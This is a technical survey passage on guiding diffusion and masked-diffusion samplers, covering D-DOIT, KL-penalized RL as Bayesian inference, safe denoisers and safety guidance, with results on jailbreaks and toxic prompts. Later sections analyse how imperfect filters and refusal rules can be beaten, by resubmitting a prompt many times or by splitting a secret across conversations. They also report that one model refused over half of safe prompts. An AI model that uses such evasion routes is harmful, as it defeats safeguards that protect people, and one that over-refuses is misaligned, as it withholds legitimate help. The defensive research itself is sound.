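Masked diffusion models start with every token hidden and reveal several positions at each step. *D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the DOIT method to these models. The exact transform is the one for Markov chains, where the state is the whole partly masked sequence. Because every run starts from the same fully hidden sequence, the starting distribution needs no correction, and the finished samples follow the tilted law exactly.

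This guarantee holds only for the exact h. Like the practical version of DOIT, D-DOIT draws several candidates for the next state and chooses among them by scoring a predicted completion of each. It fills in all the hidden positions independently, so it can misestimate h. For example, suppose two hidden letters must match and the model would always reveal AA or TT, with equal probability. The true h is 1, but filling in the letters independently produces a match only half the time.

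Wu and colleagues also make the proposed states more varied without correcting for the change, exaggerate the differences between scores, and sometimes keep the best of several finished sequences. They state that the exact guarantee does not apply to the practical sampler. Drawing more candidates does not remove these biases.

The D-DOIT experiments used DNA and protein sequences, not text. When designing DNA to activate genes in liver cells, D-DOIT raised the median predicted activity from 0.17 without guidance to 6.19, compared with 6.04 for SVDD in about the same time. Reaching 6.19 took 54,272 model evaluations per sequence, compared with 128 for unguided sampling. A harder task was to activate genes in one cell type but not in others. On that task, choosing the best of 708 unguided sequences achieved much of the same gain in about the same time. In protein design, 68.1 per cent of guided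 sequences met the targets for both predicted stability and structure, compared with 34.4 per cent of unguided ones.

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) runs several sampling processes in parallel and weights each by the model's confidence in the tokens it reveals. This favours texts the model is confident about, but does not condition on an external constraint.

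### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

Training can also move a language model towards the tilted law, which maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this optimum as a Bayesian posterior. The base law serves as the prior and exp(r(x)/λ) as the likelihood. Training is then variational inference, which searches for the network closest to the posterior.

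Korbak and colleagues dispute the ordinary view of reinforcement learning. They argue that without the KL penalty, the model would collapse onto the highest-scoring texts even if the reward perfectly reflected human preferences. They also point to methods that match a target distribution by minimizing a different divergence, which work about as well as reinforcement learning but are not equivalent to it. They conclude that matching a distribution, not maximizing reward, explains the success of KL-penalized training.

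This view separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, so a bad result can come from a badly specified reward or a poor approximation. It also allows sampling to replace training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the equivalence to black-box agents. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing training settings. It also doesn't explain why reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training.

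The equivalence describes the optimum, but later work shows how training can fall short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian interpretation but notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training early at the same KL divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that several implementations of the penalty do not produce the intended gradient, so they optimize a different objective.

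The direction of the divergence also matters, as it did in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments with Lean. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that common training methods minimize KL(Q‖target), and that minimizing KL(target‖Q) is difficult because it requires samples from the target. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a penalty on KL(Q‖P) led to a single style of solution, while a penalty on KL(P‖Q) preserved several.

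*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a penalty preserves variety when the base model is already capable, but lowers accuracy on the training tasks. Accuracy falls because the ordinary penalty also applies to changes that make the model more accurate. In the two-token example, raising the share of valid texts from 10.9 to 100 per cent incurs a penalty of at least −log 0.109 = 2.2 nats, even if the valid texts keep the right proportions.

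*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore penalizes only KL(Q(·|E)‖P(·|E)), the change in proportions among correct answers. This penalty is zero if all the probability moves into E and the proportions inside E stay the same. In tests on several mathematics datasets, it gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

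## Safety constraints and conditioning on harmless output

When E is the set of harmless outputs, it usually contains most of what the base model generates, so the few unsafe outputs are easier to describe than the many safe ones. Several recent methods therefore collect a few hundred unsafe examples and steer the sampler away from them without further training.

### The safe denoiser

The model's prediction of the clean sample z from a noisy sample x averages over both safe and unsafe possibilities. If h(t,x) is the probability that the clean sample is safe, then

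E[z | x] = h·E[z | x, safe] + (1 − h)·E[z | x, unsafe].

Solving for the average of the safe ones gives

If h is the probability that the output is safe given x, the law of total expectation gives E[z | x, safe] = E[z | x] + β*·( E[z | x] − E[z | x, unsafe] ), with β* = (1 − h)/h.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, prove this identity and call the result the safe denoiser, which pushes the ordinary prediction away from the unsafe one. The weight β* is the odds that the sample is unsafe, so it is about 0.01 when the probability of being unsafe is 1 per cent and 99 when that probability is 99 per cent. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) derives guidance with a similar weight, which grows with the density of unwanted outputs relative to wanted ones.

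The safe denoiser is the h-transform in another form. Substituting the identity into Jaiswal and Farooque's formula with the two averages gives

∇ log h(t,x) = (aₜ/bₜ²)·β*·( E[z | x] − E[z | x, unsafe] ).

When E is likely, β* is close to zero for most noisy samples, and the exact correction hardly changes them.

We can check this by reversing the running example, so that values above 1 are unsafe. Then P(E) is 0.841, and the conditioned law has a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats from the base law. At the start, the ordinary prediction is 0, the average unsafe endpoint is 1.525 and β* is 0.189. The safe prediction is therefore −0.189 × 1.525 = −0.288, which is the mean of a standard normal variable conditioned to be below 1. At t = 0.25, the added drift is −0.54 at x = 0.5 but only −0.11 at x = −0.5, where few runs would end above 1.

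### What the practical version approximates

The practical version has to estimate both the unsafe prediction and β*. For tests on nudity, Kim and colleagues used 515 images that NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, had assigned a probability above 0.6. The program estimates the unsafe prediction by averaging these images, giving more weight to those closer to the current sample. Computing β* exactly would also require comparing the sample with all the safe training images, so the program approximates it by multiplying the average closeness to the unsafe examples by a constant. It applies the correction only during the first 22 per cent of the run.

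Closeness to unsafe examples is a poor substitute for the odds that a half-denoised image will become unsafe. A half-denoised picture of people on a beach may resemble the unsafe examples and still be very likely to become an ordinary holiday photograph. The approximation pushes it away from those examples as strongly as it pushes an equally close picture that will almost certainly become unsafe.

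The approximate weight also does not depend on how risky the prompt is. At pure noise, the sample contains no information about the outcome, so β* should equal the odds of an unsafe picture under the prompt. These odds are about 25 for a prompt that leads to nudity 96.2 per cent of the time, and about 0.001 for one that does so once in 1,000 pictures. No single constant can be close to right for both prompts.

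### Results on images

In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) treat the unsafe examples as sources of a repulsive force, which they derive from a measure of distance between distributions. The safe denoiser's practical correction is a special case of this force. They also use barrier functions to argue that a push of a given total size works best early in the run. Their assumptions support this for samples on the unsafe side of the boundary, which the base model's drift may carry deeper. But the same assumptions allow the drift to carry samples on the safe side back towards the boundary, which makes a late push more valuable there. The case for early guidance therefore rests mainly on experiments, in which guiding only the first 20 or 40 per cent of the run left the fewest unsafe pictures.

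This schedule does not suit every sampler. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that with only four sampling steps, the first 20 per cent of the run contains no guided step.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) addresses prompts that mix harmful and harmless content. At each step, its method compares the direction that removes the unsafe content with the direction that preserves the rest of the prompt, and weakens or drops the correction if the two conflict.

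The table compares these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All of them except the base model include SAFREE, which filters unsafe meanings out of the prompt's representation. For three sets of adversarial prompts, the middle columns give the percentage of images that NudeNet classified as nude. FID and ClipScore are computed on images generated from ordinary captions.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | ClipScore |
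|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| With safe denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| With Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| With Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 21.0 | 30.4 |

The improvement is large, but Ring-A-Bell has only 79 prompts, so the last two rows differ by two pictures. The safe denoiser adds 0.02 seconds to the 4.22 seconds that SAFREE takes per picture. It was less effective against a broader definition of harm. With 3,000 examples covering seven categories, such as violence and self-harm, it reduced the average probability of inappropriate content from 15.3 to 14.4 per cent when combined with SAFREE, but the probability for illegal activity rose.

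Image quality on ordinary captions hardly falls by these measures, but another test shows a much larger loss. Kim and colleagues used the safe denoiser to stop a model with 1,000 image classes from generating Chihuahuas. A classifier's recognition rate for Chihuahuas fell from 68 per cent to zero, but its accuracy on pictures of the other 999 classes also fell, from 76 to 14 per cent. Exact conditioning would have left those classes almost unchanged, because a picture requested as a bus or a goldfish is already very unlikely to show a Chihuahua.

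### Changing the prompt during sampling

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same target. As in reconstruction guidance, the method approximates the probability of safety by applying a safety function to the predicted clean image. But it uses the gradient to adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, instead of the image.

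Guiding the prompt instead of the samples keeps the sampler closer to pictures the base model would generate for some prompt. In a two-dimensional test with a safety function that ranked points correctly but had the wrong shape, guiding the samples gave a more biased distribution than guiding the prompt. Changing the prompt still does not give the conditioned law. In this test, exact conditioning halves the variance, whereas moving the prompt by a fixed amount only shifts the mean.

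On adversarial prompts about violence, the method raised the share of pictures that GPT-4o judged safe from 4 to 77 per cent for SDXL and from 11 to 70 per cent for FLUX. The FLUX pictures changed considerably, with a similarity to the originals of 0.60, where 1 means identical. On ordinary captions, FLUX's picture quality fell slightly, with FID rising from 56.6 to 57.8. Because the method differentiates through the network, it increased memory use on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 8 to 45 gigabytes at full precision.

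### Results on text

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) applies the same identity to masked diffusion models for text. If we represent a token as a list with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the average of the possible tokens is the list of their probabilities. The safe denoiser therefore adjusts the probabilities the network already computes. An exact calculation would discard any unsafe example that differed from the unfinished text in even one revealed token, which would leave no examples after a few steps, so the program tolerates mismatches.

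On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of unsafe continuations fell from 38.4 to 32.6 per cent for one model and from 19.8 to 14.8 per cent for another. Results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, depended on the attack. For LLaDA-Instruct, one attack's success rate fell from 45.6 to 29.6 per cent, but another's fell only from 59.5 to 57.4 per cent.

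On harmful requests made without a special attack, steering LLaDA-Instruct toward harmless output reduced refusals from 87.4 to 6.6 per cent, but harmful answers only from 4.6 to 4.2 per cent. Because refusals are harmless, exact conditioning on harmlessness should have raised their share to 87.4/95.4 = 91.6 per cent. Either the sampler was far from the conditioned law or the automatic judge failed to recognize many refusals. Yusuf and colleagues warn that their judges may be sensitive to style, and state that the method "is not a safety certificate".

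The October 2026 revision, SADDER (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *The Tokens Strike Back*), compares the model's internal activations at each position with the average activations for harmful and safe answers, and corrects only the tokens whose activations are closer to the harmful average. The table gives results for LLaDA-Base on one set of toxic prompts. A separate language model computes perplexity, which is higher for less natural text.

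| Method | Unsafe | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Network calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
| Safety-aware denoiser | 32.4% | 29.3 | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 18.4 | 32 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 20.5 | 19.5 | 256 |

SADDER nearly removed the loss of quality on harmless prompts but made the text after toxic prompts less natural. On a second set of toxic prompts, 29.9 per cent of its text was unsafe, compared with 27.1 per cent for the original method. Generating eight texts and keeping the one with the best safety score worked better on both sets, but took eight times as many network calls.

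### When unsafe outputs are common

The identity for the safe denoiser holds for any share of unsafe data, but Yusuf and colleagues assume that this share is small. If there were about as much unsafe data as safe data, the correction would have to remove a large part of the model's distribution, and they recommend retraining in that case.

Errors in h also matter more when unsafe outputs are common. Underestimating h by 0.01 changes β* from 0.01 to 0.02 when the true h is 0.99, which hardly affects the prediction, but from 49 to 99 when the true h is 0.02. Adversarial prompts make unsafe outputs common even when unsafe examples are a tiny part of the training data, because sampling depends on the share of unsafe outputs under the prompt.

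### Does conditioning on safety make a model safe?

If every output lies in E and E contains no harmful outputs, the model never produces a harmful output. This argument is valid, but it requires a sampler that always ends in E and a detector that recognizes harm. It is useful only if the base model can give harmless outputs for the prompt. It also assumes that harm is a property of single outputs.

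The samplers above still produce some unsafe outputs, so they do not always end in E. An engineer can fix this by running the detector on each finished output and rejecting those that fail, though safety then depends on the detector's accuracy.

A detector or a set of examples serves as a measurable proxy for harm. In the nudity experiments with the safe denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow, NudeNet both selected the unsafe examples and scored the results. The scores show that the methods avoid what NudeNet detects, but they don't measure how many unsafe images it misses. Na and colleagues also used NudeNet for both guidance and scoring, though they checked the results with a second classifier. They note that what counts as safe varies with culture and individual sensitivity, so someone has to choose E before conditioning on it.

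Detectors can also classify the same outputs differently. Yusuf and colleagues tested DiffuGuard, a defence that removes and regenerates suspicious text, against a jailbreak of the model Dream-Instruct. One judge rated 33.3 per cent of the attacks as successful, while another classified 84.0 per cent of the same responses as unsafe. The defence also badly damaged the text, raising its perplexity from 11 to 537.

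### A filter that misses one harmful output in ten

Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. Rejection sampling then gives exactly the base law conditioned on passing. If a fraction q of the base model's outputs is harmful, the harmful fraction of the accepted outputs is

0.1·q / ( 0.1·q + 1 − q ).

| | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
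| Harmful before filtering | 1% | 99.9% |
| Outputs that pass | 99.1% | 10.1% |
| Harmful among those that pass | 0.1% | 99.0% |

For the ordinary prompt, the filter removes nine tenths of the harmful outputs, but a service that returned a million outputs would still return about 1,000 harmful ones. For the adversarial prompt, 99 per cent of the outputs that pass are harmful, because harmless outputs are rarer than the harmful ones the filter misses. The general bound P(B)/P(E), where B is the set of harmful outputs that pass, equals this figure exactly.

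A more accurate sampler would not help, because these are already the numbers for perfect conditioning. The harmful share for the adversarial prompt would fall to 1 per cent only if the filter missed at most about one in 100,000 harmful outputs.

### Refusing when few outputs pass

One option is for the system to refuse when P(E) is low instead of searching for an output that passes. Even the simple rule of generating one output and refusing if the filter flags it reduces the rate of harmful outputs on the adversarial prompt from 99 to 10 per cent.

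The system can estimate the pass rate by generating more outputs. Suppose it generates ten and refuses if the filter flags more than half. It answers the adversarial prompt only 0.17 per cent of the time and almost never refuses the ordinary one. But an attacker who can submit the prompt 1,000 times still has an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, and that answer will almost certainly be harmful.

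The rule also measures how often outputs pass the filter, not how often they are harmless. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt for which 99.9 per cent of outputs are harmful and the filter misses 99 per cent of the harmful ones. Then 99.0 per cent of outputs pass, compared with 99.1 per cent for the ordinary prompt. The pass rate gives no useful warning, although nearly every accepted output is harmful.

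Real filters also flag harmless outputs, so a low pass rate may come from a legitimate question about medicine or crime. Models already refuse such questions too often. In tests by Yusuf and colleagues, Dream-Instruct refused 55.5 per cent of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A version of SADDER reduced this to 17.9 per cent, but the rate of harmful answers to the matching unsafe prompts rose from 0 to 6.9 per cent.

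Guidance can hide a low P(E), which the system relies on to decide when to refuse. Under an exact h-transform every run passes, whether P(E) is 0.99 or 0.1, so the system has to estimate P(E) separately. It could test unguided outputs or measure the control effort, which averages −log P(E) when the starting noise is independent of the outcome. In the filter example, the average effort is 0.009 nats for the ordinary prompt and 2.3 nats for the adversarial one. With an approximate correction, the effort is no longer a reliable estimate of −log P(E).

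### Harms that no single output reveals

Some harms exist only in a collection of outputs. Kim and colleagues used a face model whose portraits showed women 64.0 per cent of the time, an imbalance that no single portrait shows. With 1,000 pictures of women as examples to avoid, the share fell to 55.6 per cent, though this result depends on the chosen guidance strength. Exact conditioning on "not a woman" would have removed women entirely. A tilted law would give an even split if it gave each portrait of a woman 36/64 ≈ 0.56 times the weight of a portrait of a man.

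Researchers also look for copying by comparing many outputs with the training data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on a small collection until its outputs resembled the training pictures about as closely as those pictures resembled one another. When they then used the training pictures as examples to avoid, the 95th percentile of the outputs' similarity to those pictures fell from 0.437 to 0.328. Conditioning on an event defined for a single picture can exclude close copies, but it cannot limit how often the model produces pictures that are only moderately similar.

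Outputs that are harmless alone can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a user asks for the first half of a secret password in one conversation and the second half in another. If each half is harmless alone, both answers lie in E, and conditioning makes each slightly more likely, by the factor 1/P(E). To prevent this, we would have to define E on the two conversations together. The probability h for the second answer would then depend on what the first had revealed, so a service that cannot link the conversations could not compute h.
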